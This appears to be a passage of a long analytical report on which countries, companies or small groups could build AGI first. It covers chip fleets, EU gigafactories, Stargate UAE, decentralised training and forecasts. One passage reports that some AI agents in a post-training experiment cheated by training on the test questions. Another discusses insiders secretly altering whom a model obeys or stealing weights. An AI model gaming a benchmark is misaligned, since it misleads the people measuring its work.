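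South Korea may soon have more chips than any of the other countries can use freely. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the government, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. If they are all from its Blackwell generation, they amount to roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025. But the five owners will receive them over several years and want many of them for factories, robots and online services. The government also runs a contest to build a national model, but the target is 95% of the performance of leading foreign models, so the project is not an attempt to be first.

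Much of the money or talent in Japan, Canada and Israel goes to American developers. SoftBank, Japan's largest AI investor, has put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did some of the most important early work on deep learning in Toronto and Montreal, but American companies hired many of their students. One of those students, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with offices in California and Tel Aviv.

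Singapore has money and attracts skilled people, but it has little land or electricity for large data centres. Its national programme built a recent version of its SEA-LION model on Alibaba's Qwen.

India and Russia are much larger, though size has not helped them much so far. India's national AI programme had made about 38,000 processors available to researchers and companies by late 2025. Even if each were as good as an H100, together they would have about 2% of OpenAI's computing power. Russia has plenty of energy and good mathematicians. But after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies stopped selling it advanced chips, and many programmers and researchers left.

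A national company also has trouble funding its next model. Its customers can buy a better American model or download a Chinese one for free, so it needs buyers with other priorities, such as local languages or keeping data in the country. Governments can be such buyers, but their contracts would have to be enormous to fund a frontier laboratory.

### A "CERN for AI"

Some politicians and researchers want an AI equivalent of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva where governments share machines that none of them would build alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of allied states and companies that would pool money for a shared computing cluster. The argument is that frontier training now costs more than universities and open-source groups can afford, and that building a cluster typically costs about ten times as much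 as a training run on it.

The United States would lead that partnership, so its allies would share in the result but would not develop AGI before the Americans. To develop it first, they would have to fund a cluster without American money. The EU's planned AI gigafactories give some idea of how much they could raise.

The European Commission wants up to seven AI gigafactory data centres. *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a set of slides from the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, gives preliminary figures for their minimum size in H100-equivalents and for the EU's contribution.

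| | Four medium sites | Three large sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, phase one | 4 × 25,000 | 3 × 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Chips after expansion | 4 × 75,000 | 3 × 100,000 | 600,000 |
| EU money, phase one | 4 × €100 million | 3 × €200 million | €1 billion |
| Further EU money for expansion | 4 × €400 million | 3 × €800 million | €4 billion |

National governments would match the EU's €5 billion, and the Commission hopes for at least €20 billion from private investors, for a total of €30 billion. American technology companies plan to spend more than $600 billion on data centres in 2026, according to The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*.

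The fully expanded gigafactories would have about a third of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used in December 2025, but they will not exist for years. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the sites are expected to open within 18 months of selection in early 2027, so in the second half of 2028. OpenAI expects to have at least 10 gigawatts of data centres in 2027. At its 2025 computing power per gigawatt, that would be about 9 million H100-equivalents. The first phase of all seven gigafactories combined would have less than 3% of that.

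The schedule for the EU's AI gigafactories has already slipped. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for the medium sites from November to February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that bids for the large sites are now due on 30 December. The expansion would take up to another year and depends on an EU budget that governments have not yet agreed on.

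These totals are minimums, and €30 billion should buy more. Epoch AI's projected cost for a large data centre in Abu Dhabi comes to about $19,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, and at $1.15 to the euro, €30 billion would buy about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Even so, all seven sites together would have only a fifth of what OpenAI expects to have in 2027.

With 600,000 H100s, Europe could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 24 days at the efficiency assumed earlier. The same chips would be far too few for the runs that may come next. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a run of 10^29 FLOP as possible by 2030, and that run would take these chips about 13 years.

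The gigafactories are also separate projects that different consortia will build and rent out to companies, universities and public bodies. According to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*, one group wants to spread a single gigafactory across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, which makes sense for serving local customers but not for one big training run. According to the slides, American hyperscalers can be major customers.

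European companies may not want this much computing power for training. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports complaints from industry experts and three unnamed bidders that very few companies want to rent chips to train their own models. The bidders may be exaggerating to get better terms, but they are right to complain about money, because only the €1 billion of EU money for phase one is secure.

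A real CERN for AI would have to put most of the chips and the best researchers into a single laboratory. Governments would first have to agree on its location and director, and on how to treat companies such as Mistral. Negele and colleagues warn that the EU's reliance on consensus already slows its decisions in a crisis. A laboratory trying to reach AGI first would also have to keep its methods secret from rivals while sharing them among its member states, whereas particle physicists can publish nearly everything they find.

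### Hosting someone else's chips

Gulf states have tried to gain influence by hosting American data centres. The largest is Stargate UAE, near Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) projects that the site will have about 2 million H100-equivalents in early 2028, more than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

Several parties would share control of those chips. Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own them and OpenAI will use them. G42 is an Emirati AI company headed by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the site, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi*. The UAE controls the land and the power supply, and the United States decides which chips can be exported there.

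*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) suggests measuring a state's independence in AI by the share of its computing power and frontier models that it controls itself. It compares this to air power, where a country that relies on borrowed aircraft carriers or foreign airfields can lose access to them. Stargate UAE could greatly increase the computing power in the UAE while adding very little that the state controls. If OpenAI trained the first AGI there, the developer would still be an American company.

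Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* describes Gulf officials' hope that the best Nvidia chips would let G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain train their own frontier models. The United States was slow to grant licences. In November 2025 it authorised 35,000 Blackwell chips for G42, equivalent to roughly 80,000 to 90,000 H100s, or about 5% of what OpenAI used a month later.

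The approvals also came with conditions. The American government requires G42 and Humain to meet strict security and reporting standards, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommends that the government publish these standards so that companies know what they have to do. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that the UAE had to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. The Next Web reports that G42 might be able to get chips without licences if it had an American majority owner. G42 would then hardly be an independent Emirati contender, however.

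Electricity is not the UAE's main problem. At full load, Stargate UAE would use almost three times as much as all the country's data centres do now, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). But the UAE is building a $6.1 billion solar and battery project to supply 1 gigawatt around the clock from 2027, and a 1-gigawatt gas-fired plant for data centres. State-backed companies plan much of the generation, transmission and demand together, so a site there can avoid the long wait for a grid connection that many American projects face.

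War is a greater danger. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video showing the location of Stargate UAE. *Iran threatens to "annihilate" Stargate AI data center* (Thubron, 2026) reports that they threatened to strike it if the United States attacked Iranian power plants. In October, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards repeated the threat against data centres in the region.

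Sources told Reuters in September that the UAE would probably split the 5-gigawatt campus planned around Stargate into a network of smaller sites, some of them underground. G42 said work was going ahead as planned. Several sites are harder to destroy in one attack than a single campus, but each needs its own grid connection and cooling, and chips spread across the country are less useful for a large training run.

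The UAE could try to seize the chips. Two million H100-equivalents would be a very large fleet by 2025 standards, and they would keep working for a while without American help. But OpenAI could delete its weights or withdraw its staff, and the US government could stop the supply of new chips and spare parts. The UAE also depends on the United States for much of its air defence, which it would especially need while Iran was threatening the site.

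### Trading on a chokepoint

The Netherlands is home to ASML, Taiwan to TSMC, South Korea to the two largest makers of high-bandwidth memory, and Japan to many suppliers of chipmaking equipment and materials. These countries could in principle demand computing power or access to the best models in return for continued supply.

Negele and colleagues think that Europe could use ASML and the size of its market to negotiate such access, but they expect geopolitical pressure to limit this. The United States could retaliate, because ASML's EUV machines contain light sources from ASML's factory in San Diego, and TSMC and SK Hynix use American chipmaking tools. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also rely on American military support. The suppliers would also lose their best customers, since AI chips bring in much of TSMC's and SK Hynix's profit.

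Even a successful embargo would act slowly. Suppose a coalition with a sixteenth of OpenAI's compute stopped OpenAI from adding any chips, increased its own compute fivefold each year and had equally good methods. It would draw level after

12 × ln(16) / ln(5) ≈ 21 months

OpenAI would keep all its existing chips during that time and could rent more from other American companies. The coalition would also need chip designs, software and a leading laboratory of its own. American companies might build AGI before the embargo had much effect, and the American government would be very unlikely to wait 21 months to respond. The suppliers can probably bargain for a valuable share of what others build, but that would not make them the first to develop AGI.

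### Whether another country could repeat what xAI did

The best argument that one of these countries could still lead is that a new company with enough money can build a very large fleet of AI chips in less than three years, as xAI (now SpaceXAI) did. French and Canadian companies, unlike Chinese ones, can also buy Nvidia's best chips legally.

Gulf investors could afford to fund such a company. At Stargate UAE's projected cost, a computing fleet as large as OpenAI's at the end of 2025 would cost about $33 billion. France could supply the power, since in 2024 it exported about 90 terawatt-hours more electricity than it imported, an average of 10 gigawatts. France also has researchers who want to try something other than large language models. Yann LeCun's Paris-based start-up, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in early 2026. If the leaders' approach turned out to be wrong, a Gulf-funded company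 in France might find the right one first and have the chips to use it.

That would take a lot of luck. xAI had Musk's money, American sites and plenty of experienced engineers nearby, but never held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The leaders' chip fleets have also grown enormously since 2025. Matching OpenAI's likely fleet at the end of 2026 would cost $85–105 billion, and matching its plan for 2027 would cost about $170 billion, excluding spending on researchers and experiments.

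If a company outside the United States and China found a new method, American companies could copy it or buy the company while it was still small, as Google did with DeepMind.

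## Terrorist groups, criminals and small private groups

A terrorist group or a handful of volunteers has far fewer resources than a French company backed by Gulf money. Most warnings about terrorists and AI concern misuse, such as using a model to plan an attack or write malicious software. Misuse requires only access to a system that somebody else built. Building AGI before anyone else is much harder, so a group could be very dangerous with AI and still have almost no chance of being first.

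Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect dangerous abilities to usually appear first in the models of the largest spenders and to reach smaller actors later. They allow for exceptions among narrow models. AlphaFold, for example, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, but it predicts protein structures and is not a general system.

### The case for taking rogue actors seriously

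In 2018, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy warned against assuming that rogue actors could not overcome the obstacles they faced. They pointed out that large companies were giving away their machine-learning software. They also mentioned terrorists who had turned shop-bought drones into weapons, and the WannaCry ransomware, which infected computers around the world even though its makers seemed poorly organised.

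Their argument was more plausible at the time. In 2018 OpenAI trained its first GPT model in about a month on eight graphics processors, which a determined hobbyist could have afforded. The software is still free, but a training run the size of Grok 4's would take 100,000 H100 processors almost five months.

The drone and WannaCry examples are also weak evidence that a small group could invent AGI, because both involve people doing harm with technology they didn't invent. The drones came from a shop, and WannaCry spread with a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and lost control of. In December 2017 the American government blamed the WannaCry attack on North Korea, which is a state, not a small rogue group.

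### Buying or renting chips

The richest groups could afford one large training run. Researchers at King's College London estimated that Islamic State took in up to $1.9 billion in 2014. In the worked example, a training run the size of Grok 4's costs $0.7 billion. But Islamic State also had to pay fighters and govern territory, and a single training run is only a small part of a leading developer's spending. Some drug cartels may have more money, but they can profit from existing models much sooner than from a research programme.

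A group that bought its own chips would also have to hide them. In data centres as efficient as OpenAI's, 100,000 H100s draw about 110 megawatts, roughly as much as 90,000 American homes. The electricity company would have to know about a site that large. Smugglers have brought far more than 100,000 chips into China, but their customers had data centres to put them in and a government with little reason to object.

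A warehouse could hide 1,000 H100s, which would draw about 1.1 megawatts and cost roughly $19 million at the price projected for Stargate UAE. In a year they could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than half of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. They could match the estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP used to train Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in under six months. But Moonshot has about 300 employees and needed additional compute for experiments. Even if a group succeeded, its model would be similar to Kimi K2.5, which became free to download in January 2026.

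A group that rents chips from a cloud company does not need its own data centre or power supply. A front company could probably rent a few hundred chips without attracting much attention. A frontier-sized training run would require most of a large data centre for months, and very few companies rent or use that much. The provider would want to know who was paying, and it could switch off the chips at any point in the run. A front company might deceive the provider for a while, as others have deceived chip sellers. No terrorist or criminal group is publicly known to have trained a frontier model on bought or rented hardware.

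### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is probably the best documented case of a terrorist group with both money and scientists. By some estimates it had as much as $1 billion in assets in the mid-1990s, much of it in land and businesses. Its members included trained chemists, physicists and biologists. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

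Aum's weapons programme did badly for a group with its resources. The factory it built to make sarin by the tonne never worked properly, and its attempts at biological weapons caused no known deaths. States had mastered sarin decades earlier, and a group that struggles to copy an old technology is unlikely to beat well-equipped rivals to something nobody has made. Aum would also have had too little money to compete today. Its entire $1 billion would buy about 53,000 H100-equivalents at Stargate UAE's projected price, or 3% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

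The comparison is limited because one cult's failures can't establish what every such group would do. Aum had to handle dangerous chemicals, whereas someone training a model can find out within hours whether a code change worked, and can ask an AI for help. Aum's case also gives little reassurance that the authorities would act in time, since police had found chemical traces of sarin production near the cult's compound months before the subway attack.

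### Pooling volunteers' machines

Volunteers can avoid the cost of a data centre by training one model on many computers connected over the internet. The main technical problem is slow connections, because in ordinary training the chips exchange their corrections to the weights after every batch of text. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that each exchange would take about eight days for DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights, at 32 bits per correction and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. The full run has about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take more than 5,000 years.

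Researchers have found ways to send much less data. With a method called DiLoCo, each computer trains alone for many steps and then shares the sum of its changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes a run that exchanged data every 30 steps and sent only the largest changes, stored in very few bits. This made each exchange more than 146 times smaller, so together the two savings cut traffic about 4,400-fold (30 × 146). The same reduction would shorten the 5,000 years in the DeepSeek example to a little over a year. Epoch AI therefore thinks that frontier-sized training over the internet is probably technically feasible.

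These savings make training less efficient. With DiLoCo, going from one computer to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a network of 10,000 computers would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to train an equally good model.

A network open to strangers also has to deal with cheats and mistakes. In the Covenant run, software checked whether contributions reduced the model's prediction error on a sample of text, then decided which to use and rewarded the people who had sent them. The run used Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network, to coordinate the payments.

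Each participant in the run was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which cost several hundred thousand dollars, so most were not hobbyists with gaming computers. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) puts the number of participants at more than 70. Jack Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, counts about 20, with perhaps 160 chips between them. Both figures could be right if participants came and went during the run.

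The table compares Covenant-72B with runs by two start-ups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research. The FLOP figures use the rule of thumb 6 × weights × tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Training FLOP | Grok 4's compute, as a multiple | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 8,300 | 32.7% |
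| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1,700 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,050 | 67.1% |

When Covenant-72B appeared in March 2026, it was about as good as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, so it was nearly three years behind. Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the Consilience run as proof that the method works over the internet, and announces a move to several new models with more emphasis on quality.

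0G Labs (2026) disputes Covenant's record, claiming to have trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025. But the number of weights doesn't determine how much compute went into training, and the company was only beginning a public retraining of the model in March 2026.

#### Whether volunteers could catch up

The compute in decentralised runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, compared with fivefold at the frontier. The gap therefore shrinks fourfold each year if both trends continue, and a 1,000-fold gap would close in

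ln(1,000) / ln(20 / 5) ≈ 5 years

Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years from the end of 2025, but it doubts that the networks can get enough chips to keep growing so fast. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, simulated proteins for medical research. At its peak it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, or 4% of the total used to train Grok 4. The Bitcoin network is much larger, with roughly $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which would probably still have been at the frontier in 2026. But Bitcoin miners expect to be paid, and a training network would have to give people a similarly strong reason to buy so much hardware.

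Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) is more optimistic about decentralised networks. It compares them to the personal computers that displaced IBM's mainframes, and cites a June 2026 run in which the company Pluralis trained a model with 8 billion weights on thousands of processors, including some in gaming computers. The comparison is weak because a personal computer was useful by itself, while a training network needs thousands of machines to work on a single model. The data centres it competes with are also growing quickly.

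Disputes over control can also break up such networks. In 2026 Covenant AI left Bittensor, accusing Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling a network that was supposed to have no owner. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* quotes Covenant's founder, Samuel Dare, calling that promise "a lie". Others continued on the same part of the network, where there had been talk of a model with a trillion weights, but the model they produced by August has 8.6 billion. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports that this model scores 75.3% on MMLU, beating Covenant-72B, but nobody has independently reproduced the results.

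Some small groups get more computing power from a single donor. The Marin project trains models in public, and in September 2026 it started a much larger run on computing power donated by the foundation of Jensen Huang and his wife. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports 23 billion active weights and 18 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is five times the compute used for Covenant-72B but a two-hundredth of that used for Grok 4. Prime Intellect went back to a conventional cluster for its later INTELLECT-3 model.

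A volunteer network would be especially hard for terrorists to use, because they would have to recruit strangers without revealing what they were doing. However, governments might find an open network hard to shut down, because they might have to find participants in many countries. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says that a run in one large data centre is easy to detect, and warns that methods needing less communication could change this. Anyone could still watch a run that accepts all volunteers.

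### Starting from a finished model

A small group can download an open-weight model and adapt it with a modest number of chips, and nobody is likely to notice if it does so privately. This makes open weights the easiest route to misuse. But a group that wanted to develop AGI first would start months behind the best closed models and would have to match the leading developers' post-training with far less compute.

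Reinforcement learning is somewhat easier to decentralise than pre-training, because many computers can work on separate attempts. Prime Intellect used contributions from more than 800 machines to post-train an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights, though that model was far smaller than those at the frontier.

AI agents may soon supply some of the missing expertise. Clark describes an experiment in which agents had 10 hours on a single H100 to improve a small model's score on a chosen test. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untouched models and 51.1% for versions post-trained by the models' own developers. Some agents in the experiment cheated by training on the test questions. Newer agents probably score higher. Such agents make small groups more capable, but a large developer can run many more of them.

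Pilz and colleagues list major terrorist groups among those who might try to steal a leading developer's model weights. A non-state group would probably find the theft harder than a foreign intelligence service would, though it might hire criminals or find an accomplice inside the company. No such group is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model.

Suppose a group with 1,000 H100s steals OpenAI's most advanced model one training step before AGI, and OpenAI then waits 90 days before taking that step. OpenAI has about 1,740 times as much compute, even by the figures for the end of 2025. By the earlier formula, the thief finishes first only if the last step would take OpenAI less than

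90 / (1,740 − 1) ≈ 0.05 days

or about 75 minutes. The group would have to be extraordinarily lucky to steal a model that close to AGI.

### Why small groups arrive late

Small groups benefit from the falling cost of AI. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an image classifier with 93% accuracy, which cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of almost fourfold a year. If one company's claim is right, the cost of matching GPT-3 fell about threefold a year between 2020 and 2022.

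The time until a group can afford a given capability is

years = ln(cost now / what the group can pay) / ln(yearly fall in cost)

If costs fall fourfold a year, a $1 billion training run would cost $1 million after about five years. The table shows the results for different rates, including a 60-fold case, which is MIRI's highest average for catch-up progress.

| Yearly fall in cost | Until a $1 billion run costs $10 million | Until it costs $1 million |
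|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 4-fold | 3.3 years | 5 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 3 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, in which a fixed capability gets cheaper and more people can have it. The same improvements also produce a performance effect, in which everyone can train a better model for the same money. By the time a run that once cost $1 billion costs $1 million, a developer that still spends $1 billion gets 1,000 times as much effective compute as it did before. Faster progress lets a small group afford the $1 million run sooner, but at every rate in the table the large developer still has 1,000 times as much effective compute as the small group.

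The real advantage is probably larger, because leading developers increase their spending and keep their best methods secret. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in computing power in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

The access effect matters more for misuse, since a terrorist doesn't need the best model in the world, but the performance effect matters more for who develops AGI first, because the largest spenders should normally cross any new threshold before anyone else. Pilz and colleagues expect small actors to catch up where performance hits a ceiling, though this only lets those actors match what the leaders already have. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra compute could no longer improve them much.

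Small groups could start to catch up if every large developer stopped just short of AGI. If the cost of a given capability fell fourfold each year, a group with $100 million could afford one that initially cost $1 billion after about 20 months, while a group with $1 million would need about five years. Both would probably take longer, because methods would improve more slowly if the large developers stopped doing research.

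### A cheap new method or an insider

A small group might still be first if it found a way to build AGI with far less compute. With 1,000 H100s, it would need a method about 1,740 times as efficient as OpenAI's to offset OpenAI's compute advantage at the end of 2025. Gains of that size may be possible in narrow fields. Open Athena says its MarinDNA model rivals a much larger genetics model, Evo 2 40B, with about 1,980 times less training compute. But this is the project's own claim, and far fewer people have worked on making genetics models efficient than on doing the same for general models.

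A university team or start-up is more likely than a terrorist group to find such a method, because its researchers can talk to colleagues, publish early results and hire people who want a normal career. A team that found one would be tempted to publish it, after which large developers could copy it, or to raise money to scale it up, in which case the team might soon become a large company.

An insider at a leading developer could secretly use the employer's chips, data and methods. But even 1% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would not be enough, since a training run the size of Grok 4's would take more than two years. Colleagues would also probably notice that thousands of chips were unavailable for their own experiments.

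An insider could more realistically wait for the company to build AGI and then copy it or change whom it obeys. People with authorised access have leaked models before. In 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model to selected researchers, and the weights were on a public forum about a week later. A copy would still need a lot of hardware to run, and the company could improve its own version faster. Someone who secretly changed the original could use the company's data centres. The insider might then be the first to control AGI, even though the company built it.

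## Forecasts of who will be first

Most people who have published a forecast expect an American company to build the first AGI. Few of them give a probability, and their arguments depend heavily on assumptions about chips and when AGI will arrive.

### Forecasts based on compute

The AI Futures Project, a small American forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028. Many readers thought this underestimated China, and the group answered them in *Why America Wins*.

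It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and it expected these shares to hold through 2027. In the scenario, China puts two-thirds of its chips into one national project, which then has 10% of world compute. The leading American company has 15–20%, or 1.5 to 2 times as much. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that advantage equals a lead of two to three months.

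The group meant these assumptions to be generous to China, and so far they have been. No Chinese national project is publicly known, and China's share of compute looks closer to 10% than 15%. The gap in mid-2026 was also slightly wider than the group expected, at five to eight months by release date.

Its argument about talent is weaker. The group estimates that multiplying the number of top researchers by 1,000 would speed up progress only 25-fold, because experiments would have to wait for chips. It concludes that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would barely matter. But if each doubling of talent has the same proportional effect, the group's own figures imply

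speed-up = talent ratio^0.47

so twice the talent gives 1.4 times the speed and four times the talent gives 1.9. That would matter a lot over several years. The group doubts that China has such an advantage, however, and China's shortage of chips would absorb some of the benefit.

The forecast depends most on when AGI arrives. The AI Futures Project expects the crucial period to be 2027–2028 and agrees that China would be in a strong position if it came in the 2030s. If chip controls are loosely enforced, the group expects the American lead to shrink to almost nothing in 2030. As of late October 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030. If that date is right, an American win is much less certain than the title of the group's analysis suggests, unless the US government enforces the chip controls well.

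Enforcement is also central to Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, which describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States stops chip smuggling, the renting of chips abroad and distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, it fails to stop them and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic warns in the introduction that China could overtake America, but in the detailed version of the second scenario American companies still develop the technology first, so the scenarios differ mainly in the size of the American lead.

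Chips alone would not produce the larger leads. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times China's compute. That would amount to a lead of 11 to 12 months if effective compute grows 10- to 15-fold a year. At those rates, a 24-month lead would require 100 to 225 times China's compute. Anthropic argues that a compute advantage also produces better algorithms, especially once AI does more of the research. Better algorithms could explain a longer lead, but only if Chinese developers could not copy them quickly.

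Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that these policies would restrict and gives no probability for either scenario, so its paper is better evidence of what it wants the US government to do than of what will happen. Since May, the government has restricted the renting of chips abroad but also approved large sales of H200s to China, so it has taken steps towards both scenarios.

### Broader assessments and scenarios

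*Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (May 2025), by Recorded Future, a company that analyses security threats, compares the two countries on six factors: funding, regulation, talent, adoption, model performance and compute. The company's analysts found that China was behind, or at least not clearly ahead, on all six. They judged China "unlikely to sustainably surpass" the United States by 2030, the year by which China's government wants to lead the world in AI.

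Because of the word "sustainably", Recorded Future's forecast could be correct even if a Chinese company built the first AGI. Recorded Future also thinks Chinese models may outperform American ones at times, and a brief lead would be enough to get there first. It assumes that American AI development can keep its current pace and advantages, which is much of what the forecast is supposed to show. Its analysts warn that cuts to science funding and action against foreign students could weaken the American position.

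RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of outcomes. The researchers reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews. They sorted the scenarios by how centralised AGI development is and by who gains from it.

| Outcome | Decentralised development | Centralised development |
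|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues chose these scenarios for their impact, not their likelihood, so the two in which America's adversaries gain do not imply a 25% chance of that outcome. The scenarios are also mostly about power after AGI. In RAND's newsletter summary, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), the United States leads other countries in "The New '90s", while "Cold War 2" strengthens American rivals, especially China. Non-state groups could become much more powerful if development is decentralised, even if they don't build AGI first.

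Other studies choose the contenders in advance. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a two-player game between the United States and China. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also concentrate on those two countries. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and considers what each country would do if it or its rival had AGI. It names no winner, though it doubts that AGI is as central a goal in China as in Silicon Valley. These studies leave out other countries by design, so they provide no evidence that those countries can't win. In one of the five scenarios in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank CFG, Europe gains ground after American investment stalls.

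### Prediction markets

Forecasting sites give probabilities, but many of their AGI questions are not about who will build it first. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* relists a market from the betting exchange Kalshi that gave a 64% chance of a company announcing AGI before 2029. The market counts any official, explicit claim by a company that it has achieved AGI, even a false one. In late 2025, Kalshi and a rival exchange, Polymarket, put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI in 2026 at 11% to 15%, according to The Information. Greg Brockman's personal opinion that OpenAI had reached AGI shows how much can depend on the wording of such a bet.

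In other markets, traders bet on which company will have the best model on a certain date. Prices that Solflare listed around January 2026 implied a 51% chance that Google's Gemini would be the best AI at the end of the year and a 24% chance that xAI's Grok would be. That left at most about 25% for everyone else, including OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leaders by June. Even a correct forecast would reveal little about who will develop AGI first, because the lead changes so often.

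Only a few forecasting questions are directly about who will be first. Metaculus opened *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* in August 2025. Manifold has a similar question, *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, on which people bet play money.

| Site and date | Participants | Google (Alphabet) | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, April 2025 | not given | 20% | 31% | 16% |
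| Manifold, November 2025 | 60 | 24% | 29% | 12% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | 61 | 35.2% | 21.5% | 17.7% |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | 78 | 33.1% | 21.6% | 26.4% |

Manifold and Metaculus may have different favourites partly because their rules differ. Manifold's market closes at the end of 2029. To win, a developer has to show publicly that its AI can do at least 95% of remote jobs as well as human professionals. If nobody has done so by 2030, the developer that has made the most progress wins. Metaculus keeps its question open until the end of 2075, which should favour a company that can pay for decades of research out of its own profits. But favourites differ even within Manifold, where The Information found two other markets with Google DeepMind ahead.

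Metaculus forecasters seem to react to recent releases. The chance they gave Anthropic rose by almost nine percentage points between November 2025 and June 2026, a period in which it announced Claude Mythos Preview. It is harder to explain why they favour Google, which has rarely held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They may give more weight to its chips and money than to its recent models.

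Neither Metaculus nor Manifold shows a separate figure for a Chinese developer, but the forecasts on both imply a rough upper limit of 19%. On Metaculus in June, that was the combined chance for everyone except Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. On Manifold in November 2025, governments had 9% and companies not listed by name had 10%. The implied chance for China is lower because the Metaculus figure includes Meta and xAI, and the Manifold figure includes governments and companies in other countries.

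Manifold's *Will China or the US announce 'AGI' first?* pays out on "yes" if either country announces AGI, so it doesn't measure which is more likely to be first. Its price of 60% in May 2026 also came from just three traders. A direct market on the two countries would be more useful. *Assessing China's importance as an AI superpower*, an older forum post, gives a 70% probability that the United States is "much more likely" to build transformative AI first. One commenter pointed out that 70% confidence in a large American advantage is different from a 70% chance that America will be first.

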